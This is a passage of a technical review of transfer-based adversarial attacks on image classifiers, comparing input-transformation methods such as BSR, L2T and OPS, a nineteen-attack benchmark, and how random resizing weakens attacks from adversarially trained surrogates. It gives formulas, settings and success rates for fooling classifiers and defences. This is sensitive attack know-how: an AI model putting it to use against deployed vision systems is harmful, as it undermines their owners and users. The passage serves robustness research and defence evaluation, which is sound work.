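The cheapest of the later methods needs no extra copies at all. The translation-invariant method (TIM) aims to average over slightly shifted images. It assumes that a small shift barely changes the map of slopes that the surrogate returns. Carrying that map back to the original pixels moves it by the same distance in the other direction, and a weighted average of shifted maps is simply the original map blurred. TIM therefore computes one gradient and smooths it with a Gaussian kernel. (If the map of slopes moved exactly with the image, the two shifts would cancel and leave no blur, so the shortcut depends on the network being less than perfectly regular.)

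The scale-invariant method (SIM) divides all pixel values by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 and averages the five gradients, relying on networks to recognise a darkened image. Admix adds a faint image from another class before this scaling. With x′ as the added image, its copies are

(x + δₜ + η · x′) / 2ⁱ, for i = 0, …, 4, with η = 0.2

The usual version draws three added images, which makes 15 copies per step. With η = 0, Admix reduces to SIM.

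The spectrum simulation method (SSM, or SSA in some papers) adds Gaussian noise to the image, uses the discrete cosine transform to express it as a sum of waves of different frequencies, randomly changes the strength of each wave, and converts the result back into pixels. DeCoWA bends the image elastically, within limits meant to keep the object recognisable. The structure invariant attack (SIA) cuts the image into blocks and gives each block its own random transformation, such as a flip, a rotation or a blur.

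Block shuffle and rotation (BSR) also works on blocks but needs only two operations. For each copy, the attacker cuts the current image into a grid, puts the blocks back in random order, and turns each one by a random angle. If Bᵢ stands for the whole operation in the i-th copy, the averaged gradient is

ḡₜ = (1/m) · Σᵢ ∇ₓJ(Bᵢ(x + δₜ), y)

and the momentum step follows as before. Liang and Pun (2025), in *Dynamic Parameter Optimization for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks*, list the official settings as a split number of 2, which gives a two-by-two grid, and a rotation of 24°.

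The chain rule carries the slopes back to the original image, as with resizing. For a pixel on a dog's ear, one copy gives the slope with the ear at the lower left, and another gives it with the ear tilted at the upper right. A change to that pixel remains after averaging only if it raises the loss in most of these positions, so BSR discourages perturbations that depend on the surrogate's sensitivity to the ear's position. BSR is meant to make the perturbation work more consistently across networks that attend to different parts of the same image.

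### Choosing the transformations during the attack

BSR applies the same kind of transformation at every step, while L2T, introduced in *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), adjusts its choice as the attack proceeds. L2T keeps a list of probabilities for drawing from a pool of ten kinds of operation with ten settings each. At each step, the attacker draws ten sequences of two operations, averages the ten resulting gradients and updates the perturbation. The attacker then measures the surrogate's loss on transformed versions of the new image and raises the probabilities of operations that gave a high loss. Updating the probabilities requires more forward passes but no more gradients with respect to the image.

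The rule is risky because a high loss may mean either that the perturbation survives the transformation or that the transformation has ruined the image, and the loss alone is not enough to tell which. Only the choice of transformations in the pool limits this risk.

Guo and colleagues dispense with learning. Their attack, operator-perturbation-based stochastic optimisation (OPS), combines random transformations with random noise. One step goes as follows.

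1. Compute the gradient at the current image, without any transformation.
2. Draw Nₑ noise patterns ν. The noise is uniform, and its largest permitted size varies from 0.5ε to 3ε.
3. For each noise pattern, draw Nₚ operators from a pool that contains single operations and chains of two, three and four, in equal numbers. The basic operations are common training augmentations, the scaling used in SIM, and the resizing and padding of diverse inputs.
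4. Add the noise to the current image, apply each operator to the result, and compute the gradient.
5. Average all the gradients and take a momentum step.

In symbols, with Rⱼₖ as the k-th operator drawn for the j-th noise pattern:

ḡₜ = [ ∇ₓJ(x + δₜ, y) + Σⱼ Σₖ ∇ₓJ(Rⱼₖ(x + δₜ + νⱼ), y) ] / (Nₑ · Nₚ + 1)

By default, Nₑ and Nₚ are both 5, so each step takes 26 gradient evaluations and a ten-step run takes 260, compared with 10 for MI-FGSM.

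Two perturbations within the budget can differ by at most 2ε at any pixel value, but the noise in OPS reaches 3ε. OPS can therefore sample values farther from its path than any other permitted perturbation could be. It still does not cover the whole budget, because an image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and uniform noise over so many values almost never resembles an optimised perturbation. OPS averages over a wide region around its path without sampling the good perturbations that other paths might find.

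### Nineteen attacks under one protocol

Each of these methods was originally tested in its own experiments, with its own surrogates and baselines. In February 2026, Wang and colleagues published a benchmark that tests nineteen input-transformation attacks under the same conditions. They used 1,000 ImageNet images, ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a perturbation budget of 16/255, ten steps of 1.6/255, and momentum as the base attack unless a method replaces it.

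The thirteen models are the surrogate, three other convolutional networks, four transformers and five defences. One defence is an adversarially trained model. HGD and NRP each clean the image with a trained network. Randomised smoothing classifies noisy copies of the image, and DiffPure adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator.

The published averages include the surrogate, which nearly every attack fools, so leaving it out lowers the averages of weak attacks most. The table gives success rates in per cent. It also gives the number of gradient evaluations each attack uses in its usual settings, if Yun and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues or Guo and colleagues report that number.

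| Attack | Gradient evaluations per step | Average, all 13 models | Average without the surrogate | ViT alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 1 | 38.3 | 33.1 | 14.5 |
| TIM | 1 | 38.8 | 33.9 | 15.3 |
| SIM | 5 | 47.9 | 43.5 | 24.5 |
| Diverse inputs (DIM) | 1 | 49.6 | 45.6 | 27.5 |
| Admix | 15 | 56.6 | 53.0 | 32.5 |
| DEM | several | 68.1 | 65.5 | 48.2 |
| SSM | several | 68.7 | 66.3 | 50.7 |
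| SIA | several | 71.1 | 68.8 | 50.0 |
| BSR | several | 74.0 | 71.9 | 54.3 |
| DeCoWA | several | 74.4 | 72.9 | 59.8 |
| L2T | 10 | 76.4 | 74.5 | 63.2 |
| OPS | 26 | 91.2 | 90.4 | 90.6 |

An average over such different targets can hide large effects in opposite directions. TIM's average success rate is only half a percentage point above plain momentum's, but TIM raises success against DiffPure from 13.3% to 32.3% and lowers it on Swin from 28.1% to 19.0%. TIM blurs the gradient, which produces a smoother perturbation that is harder to remove and apparently worse at fooling transformers.

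On the adversarially trained model, plain I-FGSM scores 39.7%, and every other attack in the table except OPS scores between 40% and 51%. Most of that is probably error on images the model would misclassify without an attack, so the differences between attacks are more informative here than the rates.

Small differences mean little in any column. With 1,000 images, a success rate of 75% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and averaging over models helps less than it seems to, because all the models see the same images. BSR and DeCoWA are level for practical purposes. (The benchmark's first author had a hand in designing Admix, SIA and BSR, none of which comes out on top.)

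### Whether the comparison is fair on cost

The attacks all take ten steps, but a step of OPS requires at least 26 times as much computation as a step of diverse inputs in its default setting. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that many recent attacks succeed by computing extra gradients, and they recommend that future papers report this overhead. In their own article, they don't state how many copies each attack uses, and they give the hyperparameters only in the accompanying code.

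DEM, the diversity ensemble method, does little more than average the gradients of several copies of an image, each resized by a different factor. It scores 68.1, compared with 49.6 for diverse inputs, which uses a single copy. Of the fifteen attacks listed after DEM in the benchmark's table, seven score lower, including Admix and several more elaborate methods, and one scores the same. Wang and colleagues reasonably conclude that authors had been leaving a strong, simple method out of their comparisons.

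Guo and colleagues plotted success against running time, with ResNet-18 as surrogate and ViT as target. Diverse inputs and DEM both achieved more than OPS for the same running time. Guo and colleagues explain that most of the operators in their pool are less effective than random resizing, which a small sample often misses. OPS has the advantage at longer running times, where its success continues to rise.

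A comparison with the original experiments gives a hint of how much computation the benchmark's version of OPS used. Guo and colleagues varied the number of samples and compared OPS with other attacks on the same target. The table gives the success rates on ViT, in per cent, for ten-step attacks crafted on ResNet-18.

| Attack | Gradient evaluations per step | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| BSR | several | 41.1 |
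| L2T | 10 or more | 51.6 |
| DeCoWA | several | 56.1 |
| OPS, 5 × 5 samples | 26 | 58.7 |
| OPS, 10 × 10 samples | 101 | 71.2 |
| OPS, 30 × 30 samples | 901 | 76.3 |

In the original experiments, OPS in its default setting leads BSR by 17.6 points and DeCoWA by 2.6. In the benchmark, its leads on the same target are 36.3 and 30.8. Only the largest setting in the original experiments comes near the benchmark's lead over BSR, and it still falls short of the lead over DeCoWA. The surrogates differ, so this doesn't prove anything, but it suggests that the benchmark may have run OPS with many more than 26 gradients per step. If so, OPS's benchmark score of 91.2 shows what an attack can achieve with a very large amount of computation.

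A fairer test holds the number of copies constant. In their work on model front ends, Liu and colleagues gave SIA, DeCoWA, OPS and three other attacks 21 copies per step. They used five surrogates and eleven targets, which made 51 pairings after excluding those where the surrogate and target were the same model. Their own attack, which stretches parts of the image and tilts the whole in perspective, had the best result in 31. The test may have favoured their own attack, but OPS did not dominate it as it dominates the benchmark. When they increased the number of copies from 10 to 101, success generally rose for every method, though at different rates.

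Computation therefore explains part of the ranking but not all of it, because more samples help only if an attack has something new to sample. Yun and colleagues found that giving older attacks extra copies slowed them down and hardly improved transfer.

### Does more variety always help?

Zhu and colleagues argue that adding more transformed images does not always help, because some combinations of transformations destroy information that a transferable attack depends on. This differs from the usual account of augmentation, which suggests that more variety should improve transfer.

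Their evidence for this is slight. They applied five operations to five images, attacking nine targets from ResNet-18. In one set of three-step runs, the best sequence was to shuffle, rotate and shuffle again, while a sequence of three different operations did worst of those shown. These runs tested variety between steps, not the number of copies within a step. When they varied the number of copies, average success rose steadily from 75.7% with one copy to 91.1% with twenty, then by only another 1.5 points up to fifty.

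The L2T paper's results also don't fully support learning which transformations to use over choosing them at random. Replacing the learned choice with a random one lowered L2T's score by at least 31 points in every comparison the paper reports. Yet OPS chooses at random and beats L2T even in its default setting, by a small margin on most targets. Random choice may work badly with one pool of transformations and few samples, but well with a different pool and many samples.

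Yun and colleagues made a far more systematic study of 46 augmentations borrowed from ordinary training. They compared serial composition, which applies one operation after another to the same copy of an image, with parallel composition, which applies each operation to a separate copy and averages the gradients. With Inception-v3 as surrogate, the same set of operations gave an average transfer of 88.9% in parallel and 26.1% in series.

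The surrogate's accuracy on clean images suggests why. It classified 82.4% of the parallel copies correctly but only 21.0% of the serial ones. This is the best evidence here for the condition of Lin and colleagues: once the transformed image no longer looks like its own class to the surrogate, the gradients are of little use. (Short chains can still be safe. L2T gained about eight points from applying two operations in sequence rather than one, and OPS uses chains of up to four.)

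After choosing parallel composition, Yun and colleagues tested all 128 combinations of seven augmentation methods. Adding a method nearly always improved transfer or left it unchanged. The exceptions were sharpening and a style transfer based on a Picasso self-portrait. The best combination used every method except the style transfer. A genetic search over the full set of augmentations then selected 33, which require 165 copies per step.

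Adding a method in parallel also adds copies, so this pattern alone doesn't show whether variety or quantity improves transfer. In a further test that separates the two, Yun and colleagues drew only 30 of the 165 copies, and the attack ran seven times faster and transferred about as well. Once the sample is reasonably large, the combination's success seems to come from the range of transformations it draws from.

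The headline figures should be discounted somewhat because the searches selected combinations by their success on the same ImageNet networks that later served as targets. On the normally trained targets, the 33-augmentation attack averaged 92.6%, compared with 85.0% for the best earlier attack. Its lead was much smaller on Google's commercial image classifier, which played no part in the selection, at 82.1% to 81.3%. The earlier attack used a single copy per step for 100 steps, which required 100 gradient evaluations per surrogate, while the 33-augmentation attack required 1,650.

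### Smoother gradients and stronger transformations

Yun and colleagues offer an explanation based on smoothness. If the length of the surrogate's gradient never exceeds I, then its average over standard normal noise added to the image changes by at most I · √(2/π) per unit of distance. Wider noise lowers this limit. A smoother gradient changes less between steps, so it should be less affected by small irregularities in the surrogate's class boundaries.

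Yun and colleagues measured the similarity of successive gradients in their attacks and found that transfer tended to rise with it. But the attack with added Gaussian noise had the most similar gradients and transferred slightly worse than the winner of their seven-method search. Smoother gradients may therefore be part of the explanation, as they also say.

Success depends on a transformation's strength as well as its type. Liang and Pun varied the strength of five simple transformations (translation, block shuffling, rotation, noise and resizing) in runs of 2 to 500 steps. Success rose and then fell as strength increased, and the best strength was generally higher for longer runs. With ResNet-50 as surrogate and a wider version of it as target, noise was the best of four transformations after two steps, at 76.0%, but the worst after 500, at 88.5%. Translation rose from 68.7% to 98.0% over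 the same range. The benchmark's ranking, made after ten steps, may therefore not hold for longer runs.

Their resizing figures bear on the overfitting of a single path. They used one transformer to attack another, following one path in each run. When resizing shrank the image by at most a tenth, the attack scored 57.0% after two steps and 55.9% after 500. The score rose from 59.9% to 71.2% over the same range when the image could shrink by up to half. The plateau that Qin and colleagues found in long diverse-inputs runs may therefore come partly from mild resizing.

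Liang and Pun explain the rise and fall by supposing that realistic models are densest near the surrogate and become sparser with distance. On this view, a weak transformation imitates too few of them, and a strong one imitates too many classifiers that nobody would train. This explanation was designed to fit the results, and nobody has counted the realistic models. It also suggests tuning the transformation's strength. Tuning BSR for runs of 100 steps led to a four-by-four grid and 60° rotations, and raised its average on eight test networks from 87.5% to 90.7%. However, Liang and Pun found such settings by using eight other networks as a validation set, and an attacker who had those networks could also use them as surrogates.

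The number of ways an attack can distort an image is also a poor guide to how well it transfers. In *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026) compared several distortions on a single pair of networks. Plain momentum succeeded 13.7% of the time. Affine transformations, which can shift, scale, rotate and shear an image, reached 41.3%, and perspective changes, which have two more degrees of freedom, reached 49.3%. Elastic deformation allows far more distortions than either but reached only 23.0%. This is too little evidence to dismiss elastic deformation, since the best strength varies and DeCoWA does well with a constrained form of it.

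### How much room a single path leaves

Every attack in the benchmark's table keeps one perturbation and updates it once per step, using the transformed copies of the image only to choose the direction of the update. The scores are therefore useful for judging the claim that a single path is a serious handicap, because a wider search can add at most the gap between that path's success rate and 100%.

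OPS averages 96.5% on the seven undefended targets, so a method that explores several paths could improve on it by at most 3.5 points. With the five defences included, the most it could gain is 9.6 points. The corresponding figure for diverse inputs is 54.4 points. OPS closes most of that gap while following a single path, so most of the gap cannot result from following only one.

OPS has more room to improve against the defences, where it reaches 60.9% on the adversarially trained model and 69.4% against randomised smoothing, but some of the remaining images may have no perturbation within the budget that would fool the model. OPS reaches 88.9% against DiffPure, while no other attack in the same table reaches 47%. It may do so well there because it resembles the defence, as both add random noise. Xie and colleagues' attack had a similar advantage against the resize-and-pad defence.

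The bound also depends on a large perturbation budget. When Yun and colleagues halved the budget to 8/255, their 33-augmentation attack averaged 77.8% success from Inception-v3 to eleven other networks, leaving 22.2 points for possible improvement. Nor does the bound measure efficiency. Several short paths might reach the same success rate as one OPS run with fewer gradient computations.

The ranking changes for targeted attacks. In the benchmark's targeted test, which allows 300 steps, L2T averages 77.6% on the seven undefended targets, BSR 27.0% and OPS 23.7%. OPS reaches the required class on its own surrogate only 84.4% of the time, so its heavy averaging seems to prevent it from fitting even that model. (The benchmark also reports 45.2% for OPS against the adversarially trained model, where the other eight attacks in that table reach at most 0.2%. The OPS figure looks more like an error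 than a real result.) A wider search could improve on L2T by at most 22.4 points on the undefended targets. Following a single path cannot explain why BSR scores so far below L2T, because L2T follows one as well.

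## When random resizing weakens the attack

Nearly all the attacks described so far used ordinarily trained surrogates. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, kept the attack the same and changed the surrogate. Random resizing improved transfer from an ordinary network, as usual, but reduced it from an adversarially trained one. On a graph of success against p, the probability of transforming the image at each step, the two curves diverge like scissor blades.

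Jiang and Chen treat the reversal as established for the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 networks they tested, but offer only a possible explanation for it. They separately test a rule for predicting the reversal and report where it fails.

### Adversarial training and smoother gradients

Ordinary training lowers the loss on clean images. Adversarial training lowers it on the worst image within a small distance of each clean one:

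minimise over the weights: the average over training images of max J(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε_train

The training budget ε_train is separate from the budget ε that a later attacker uses.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, explain why this smooths the gradient. The worst-case loss equals the clean loss plus the rise in loss between x and the worst x + δ. If the clean image sits at a low point of the loss, the slope there is zero and the rise is roughly

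½ · σ · ε_train²

where σ is the curvature of the loss in its most sharply curved direction. Training that keeps this rise small must keep σ small, and the pressure grows with the square of the training budget. Where curvature is low, the gradient hardly changes from one image to a very similar one. Real networks only approximate the assumption of zero slope, but Zhang and colleagues also measured σ and found that it fell steadily as the training budget grew.

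Networks with a small training budget make unusually good surrogates. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) ran targeted attacks from ResNet-50 networks that differed only in training budget, measured as the perturbation's Euclidean length. Attacks from the ordinary network reached the chosen class for 40.0% of images on VGG-16 and 3.9% on ViT. With a training budget of 0.1, the rates rose to 78.8% and 33.4%. With a budget of 1, the VGG-16 rate fell to 62.4%, while the ViT rate was similar, at 36.0%. Springer and colleagues suggest that very robust networks do not use some fragile features that ordinary targets rely on, so attacks on them do not alter those features. Their attack randomly resized the image at every step, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of resizing.

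Zhang and colleagues attribute this rise and fall to a trade-off between smoothness and gradient similarity, the cosine between the surrogate's and target's gradients for the same image. As the training budget grows, smoothness improves quickly and then levels off, while similarity keeps declining. Together, the two accounted for 77% to 92% of the variation in attack success across their surrogates for CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 images in ten classes), depending on the target and the attack budget.

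### The same attack from two surrogates

For their main test, Jiang and Chen used MI-FGSM with ten steps of 2/255 and a budget of 16/255. Their version of diverse inputs shrinks the image to no less than 90% of its original side length, then pads it back to full size. Both surrogates were ResNet-50s, one trained normally and the other trained adversarially with a budget of 4/255. The test used 1,000 ImageNet images and five runs with fresh random draws. The table gives success rates in per cent with random resizing off (p = 0) and always on (p = 1).

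| Target | Ordinary surrogate, off | Ordinary surrogate, on | Robust surrogate, off | Robust surrogate, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 51.9 | 66.5 | 86.0 | 80.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 34.9 | 49.2 | 82.3 | 75.5 |
| Swin-B | 40.9 | 54.1 | 68.6 | 55.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 48.3 | 64.6 | 66.9 | 50.7 |
| Average | 44.0 | 58.6 | 76.0 | 65.7 |

All eight changes are too large to be explained by the choice of images. The gains from the ordinary surrogate are similar across targets, but the losses from the robust one range from 5.1 to 16.2 points, so Jiang and Chen claim a consistent direction but not a typical size.

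The robust surrogate is still stronger after the loss, but its lead over the ordinary surrogate with random resizing on shrinks from 17.4 points to 7.1. This matters most to people who test defences. If they attack from a robust surrogate and leave random resizing on, they use a weaker attack than they could and overrate the defence.

Jiang and Chen checked whether the reversal depended on how closely surrogate and target were related. Random resizing lowered the success of attacks from a robust ResNet-50 on an ordinary one by 11.6 points, and raised the success of attacks from an ordinary ResNet-50 on two robust ones by 1.1 and 1.3 points. Whether resizing helped in these tests depended on the surrogate, although the gains were far smaller than the 13.0 points for the ordinary surrogate against Swin-B in the same experiment. They also tested five robust surrogates, covering four training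 recipes and four architectures. Resizing lowered success by 4.5 to 18.7 points in all nine pairings of surrogates and targets from different families.

Jiang and Chen next added random resizing to ten attacks on Swin-B. All ten got worse with the robust surrogate, and nine improved with the ordinary one. The ten attacks share images and much of their method, and Jiang and Chen estimate that they amount to only four or five independent tests. On images that surrogate and target both classify correctly, the pooled effect was a loss of 3.9 points with the robust surrogate and a gain of 0.8 with the ordinary one. SSM, which changes the strength of the image's frequencies, was the one attack that did not improve with the ordinary surrogate. It lost 0.6 points there and 15.6 with the robust surrogate.

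This panel is weaker evidence than the main test. It used a different software library with different defaults, and the momentum attack from the robust surrogate lost only 1.7 points against Swin-B, compared with 13.1 in the main test. The stronger attacks also performed strangely. BSR, which tripled momentum's success on Swin in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, raised it here only from 23.9% to 25.5%. The two groups may have used different versions of Swin, but a test in which BSR barely beats plain momentum can't show much about how random resizing combines with strong transformations.

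### How much robustness it takes

Jiang and Chen also compared six ResNet-50 networks trained with budgets from 0 to 8/255, using 500 images and three runs. The table shows the attack's success rate on Swin-B (%) and the change due to random resizing on Swin-B and ViT-B (percentage points).

| Training budget (× 1/255) | Swin-B, off | Swin-B, on | Change on Swin-B | Change on ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
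| 0 | 41.2 | 54.2 | +13.0 | +16.0 |
| 0.5 | 88.4 | 82.9 | −5.5 | −0.7 |
| 1 | 86.0 | 79.1 | −6.9 | +0.1 |
| 2 | 78.4 | 65.9 | −12.5 | −5.7 |
| 4 | 62.2 | 51.3 | −10.9 | −7.4 |
| 8 | 44.4 | 37.8 | −6.6 | −9.7 |

Without random resizing, the attack succeeds most often at the smallest training budgets, as Springer and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues would expect. On Swin-B, random resizing lowers success even at the smallest budget. On ViT-B, the changes at budgets of 0.5 and 1 are within sampling error, and success clearly falls from 2 upward. The loss is largest at 2 on Swin-B but still growing at 8 on ViT-B, so its size depends on the target as well as the surrogate.

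### Smaller images

On CIFAR-10 the reversal is weaker and depends more on the settings. With a budget of 8/255, attacks from an ordinary ResNet-18 succeeded 83.9% of the time without random resizing. Success rose by 3.9 points at p = 0.4, then fell back until the gain at p = 1 was only 0.5. An experimenter who tried only p = 0 and p = 1 would have concluded that random resizing did nothing. Two robust surrogates, which started from 29.1% and 24.9%, lost 8.4 and 7.1 points by p = 1. (On these images, unlike ImageNet, the robust surrogates were much the weaker ones. Both had a large training budget, 8/255.)

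Random resizing can strengthen or weaken the attack even with ordinary CIFAR-10 surrogates. At p = 0.5, all four that Jiang and Chen tested gained between 2.1 and 3.9 points. At p = 0.8 and against a different target, two of the four lost points, one by 3.2. All nine robust surrogates lost between 4.2 and 10.0 points in the second test. When Jiang and Chen limited the shrinkage to a single pixel, every surrogate lost points, whether ordinary or robust.

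They had chosen CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, in advance to test how far the finding extends. The reversal did not appear there. At the usual resizing strength, the effect across seven surrogates ranged from −0.1 to +1.5 points. Only four of these changes were clearly different from zero. All four were gains, and three came from robust surrogates. With stronger resizing, the two groups differed slightly, as the ordinary surrogate gained 2.2 points and two of the six robust ones showed clear losses.

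Resizing may barely distort small images. But the CIFAR-100 targets were also all robust, which may matter just as much. On CIFAR-10, one robust surrogate lost 6.8 points against an ordinary VGG-16 and gained 0.1 against a robust target. The ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet also gained very little against robust targets. Jiang and Chen's design does not separate the two explanations.

### Less noise, at the price of a displaced gradient

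Their proposed mechanism uses the statistical distinction between bias, a systematic error, and variance, the scatter of repeated estimates. Averaging the estimates reduces variance but not bias.

1. A surrogate's gradient consists of a signal, which is nearly the same for very similar images, and noise, which changes with the slightest alteration to the image.
2. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, which turns the gradient away from its original direction. This happens on every surrogate.
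3. Over many random draws, much of the noise cancels.
4. An ordinary surrogate has a noisy gradient, so it gains more from the cancelling than it loses from the displacement. A robust surrogate has almost no noise to cancel, so it bears the displacement and gets little in return.

To test this, Jiang and Chen averaged the gradients of 20 random resizings of each clean image. They measured the displacement as the distance between this average and the clean gradient, divided by the clean gradient's length. It averaged 0.98 on six ordinary surrogates and 0.85 on nine robust ones, so it was similar in both groups. They then divided the scatter left in the average by the noise in a single clean gradient. A ratio above 1 means that random resizing added more scatter than there had been noise. The ratio was between 0.04 and 0.52 on the six ordinary surrogates, and between 1.4 and 134.5 on eight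 of the nine robust ones.

But the attack draws only one resizing per step, and a single draw has 20 times the scatter of an average of 20. Multiplying the published ratios by 20 gives about 1.1 for ResNet-50 and more than 1 for five of the six ordinary surrogates. One resized gradient is therefore usually noisier than the clean gradient it replaces. If noise cancels during an attack, it must do so across steps. So Jiang and Chen present the measurements as a description of the two groups' gradients, not as a causal explanation of attack success.

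The ninth robust surrogate contradicts this account. This ResNet-50, trained with a budget of 8/255, has a gradient as noisy as an ordinary network's and a ratio of 0.03, so random resizing should strengthen attacks made with it. Instead, resizing weakened them by 6.6 points against Swin-B.

Another experiment separated the effect of resizing from that of the shift caused by random padding. It used two ordinary and four robust surrogates and three targets. The transformation enlarged the image, as Xie and colleagues' original did. The table gives average success rates in per cent.

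| Surrogates | Neither | Resizing only | Shifting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.3 | 53.0 | 57.1 | 60.2 |
| Robust | 73.5 | 64.0 | 71.4 | 61.5 |

Resizing weakened attacks from robust surrogates about four times as much as shifting did, and it helped attacks from ordinary surrogates less. This fits the account, since shifting gives a new sample of the noise without blending any pixels. Similarly, replacing the usual bilinear interpolation with bicubic, which blurs less, reduced the average loss with the robust surrogate from 10.4 points to 5.1.

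### A proposition and its limits

Jiang and Chen also put the account into mathematics. Let ρ be the ratio of signal power to noise power in the clean gradient. Suppose that resizing acts on the gradient as one fixed linear operation, which turns the signal through an angle whose cosine is c. Let k be the share of noise power that survives resizing and averaging, divided by the share of signal power that survives. The squared alignment between the attack's direction and the original signal is then

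without resizing: ρ / (ρ + 1)

with resizing: c² · ρ / (ρ + k)

If k < c² < 1, resizing improves the alignment exactly when

ρ < (c² − k) / (1 − c²)

In an invented example, c² = 0.9 and k = 0.07 put the crossover at ρ = 8.3. At ρ = 1, the measured value for the ordinary ResNet-50, resizing raises the squared alignment from 0.50 to 0.84. At ρ = 37, the value for the robust ResNet-50 of the main test, resizing lowers it from 0.97 to 0.90. As ρ grows without limit, the squared alignment approaches 1 without resizing and c² with resizing, so resizing can only lower it when no noise is left.

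Jiang and Chen themselves report that this linear model does not describe the gradients they measured. When they predicted the averaged gradient by applying a fixed linear operation to the clean one, the error was 1.04 to 1.28 times the length of the clean gradient. Resizing is linear in the pixels, but the surrogate computes its gradient at the resized image, where it may be quite different. The measured constants for the ordinary ResNet-50 also lead to a wrong prediction. With c² about 0.15 and k about 0.12, the crossover is near 0.03, so the model predicts harm from a transformation that in fact added 14.6 points. A slightly fuller version, which they fixed in advance, predicted harm for seven new surrogates and was right about two. The proposition shows that a reversal can arise under simple assumptions, but the reversal in real networks may have another cause.

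In one pairing, random resizing turned success into failure for 18.5% of the images from the robust surrogate. The change in agreement between the surrogate's and target's gradients at the clean image was no different for these images than for the rest, so it doesn't explain individual results either. A running measure of how close the target was to changing its answer, taken over all ten steps, was more informative. Its median correlation with whether resizing changed the outcome was 0.34, which accounts for about 12% of the variation. The harm seems to build up along the optimisation path.

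### Predicting the effect from the surrogate

If noise decides the matter, an attacker should be able to measure it beforehand. Jiang and Chen's probe, local gradient consistency (LGC), compares the gradient at a clean image with gradients at K = 5 copies that carry random noise ξₖ of at most 1/255:

LGC(x) = (1/K) · Σₖ cos( ∇ₓJ(x, y), ∇ₓJ(x + ξₖ, y) )

A value of 1 means the gradient keeps its direction. The ordinary ResNet-50 averages about 0.64 and the robust one 0.98. The rule switches random resizing off if the surrogate's average is above 0.92 and otherwise sets p to 0.8.

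They fixed the threshold and recorded their predictions before attacking from seven new ImageNet surrogates. The rule predicted the right direction for all seven. Five ordinary networks gained between 9.8 and 23.3 points, and two robust ones lost 2.2 and 0.8, although the smaller loss could be due to chance.

The rule did worse elsewhere. On CIFAR-100, where there was hardly any effect to predict, it was right for three of seven surrogates. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary surrogates score between 0.87 and 0.94, on both sides of the threshold, and the rule wrongly switched random resizing off for VGG-16, which lost about three points. It was also wrong for the ResNet-50 with the 8/255 training budget, which scores 0.80. Applying the rule to each image separately lost 7.4 points on ViT and 6.4 on ConvNeXt compared with leaving random resizing on.

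The probe was right for 21 of 27 combinations of surrogate and dataset. The simpler rule of checking whether the surrogate had been adversarially trained was also right for 21, and attackers usually know how their own surrogate was trained. The probe might still be useful for a downloaded network of unknown history, but Jiang and Chen did not test that case.

### Noise removal or exploration

The reversal counts against the argument that augmentation works by adding diversity. Random resizing displaces the gradient by a similar amount on both kinds of surrogate, so both get new directions, but only the ordinary surrogates benefit. New directions therefore can't be valuable simply because they are new. If the bias-variance account is right, much of the benefit comes from a less noisy estimate of a direction the surrogate already had, which doesn't require the attack to explore any new part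 of the budget.

Both noise removal and exploration predict the reversal. Zhang and colleagues argue that a smoother surrogate should have fewer and wider local maxima. If random resizing helps by carrying the path out of poor maxima, it helps less on such a surrogate, and the displacement is again mostly harmful to the attack. Jiang and Chen measured gradient noise but did not count maxima or check whether different runs end in different places. Averaging the ordinary surrogate's gradient over tiny random noise at each step, without any resizing, could help separate the explanations. If that recovered most of the 14.6 points, noise removal would be the better explanation.

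Smoothness by itself does not make random resizing harmful. Zhang and colleagues also attacked from surrogates trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which searches for weights around which the training loss stays low and also smooths the input gradient somewhat. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255, adding random resizing to momentum raised the success of attacks from these surrogates on all four targets, by 0.1 to 5.1 points, though the gains were no larger than the spread between training runs. On ImageNet, momentum and random resizing together added about 27 points to the average success of attacks from a ViT trained this way, and 28 for an ordinary ViT. That comparison does not isolate the effect of resizing, but it shows no sign that resizing became harmful. These surrogates' gradients may still have enough noise for averaging to remove.

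In the experiment on training budgets, a single optimisation path on the slightly robust ResNet-50 fooled Swin-B 88.4% of the time without augmentation. A single path on the ordinary ResNet-50 fooled it 54.2% of the time with random resizing and 41.2% without. All three runs started from the clean image and had the same attack budget and number of steps. At least in this pairing, most of the ordinary attack's shortfall came from the surrogate's gradients rather than from following only one path.

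## Attacks built to leave poor local maxima

Augmentation changes the image before it reaches the surrogate. Other attacks change the method used to optimise the perturbation, usually on the grounds that an ordinary run gets stuck in a poor local maximum. Papers tend to make this claim in a sentence or two before presenting their solution, so it helps to first establish what evidence would show that a run was stuck.

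### A test for being stuck

At a local maximum of the surrogate's loss, the slopes must meet certain conditions. Let gᵢ be the slope for pixel value i at x + δ. If δᵢ lies strictly between −ε and ε, gᵢ must be zero. If δᵢ has reached ε, gᵢ may be positive, because the budget forbids going higher, and at −ε it may be negative. One number combines these conditions:

G(δ) = Σᵢ ( ε · |gᵢ| − gᵢ · δᵢ )

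Each term estimates, from the slope, how much the loss would rise if pixel value i moved to the better end of its range. No term can be negative, and every term is zero at a local maximum, so a clearly positive G means the run has not reached a local maximum. Checking this takes one gradient evaluation.

Showing that the maximum is poor also requires a run from a different start that ends at a higher loss on the surrogate or at an image that fools more targets.

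A standard run takes ten steps of ε/10 and then stops, so it may end well before it reaches a local maximum.

### A trial run for the momentum

Global momentum initialisation (GI-FGSM) begins with P steps of MI-FGSM at several times the usual step size. The attacker then throws away the perturbation, keeps the running total of gradients, and starts again from the clean image:

trial run: δₜ₊₁ = Clip( δₜ + s · α · sign(gₜ₊₁) ), for P steps, with s > 1

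attack: δ₀ = 0, g₀ = the total at the end of the trial run, then MI-FGSM as usual

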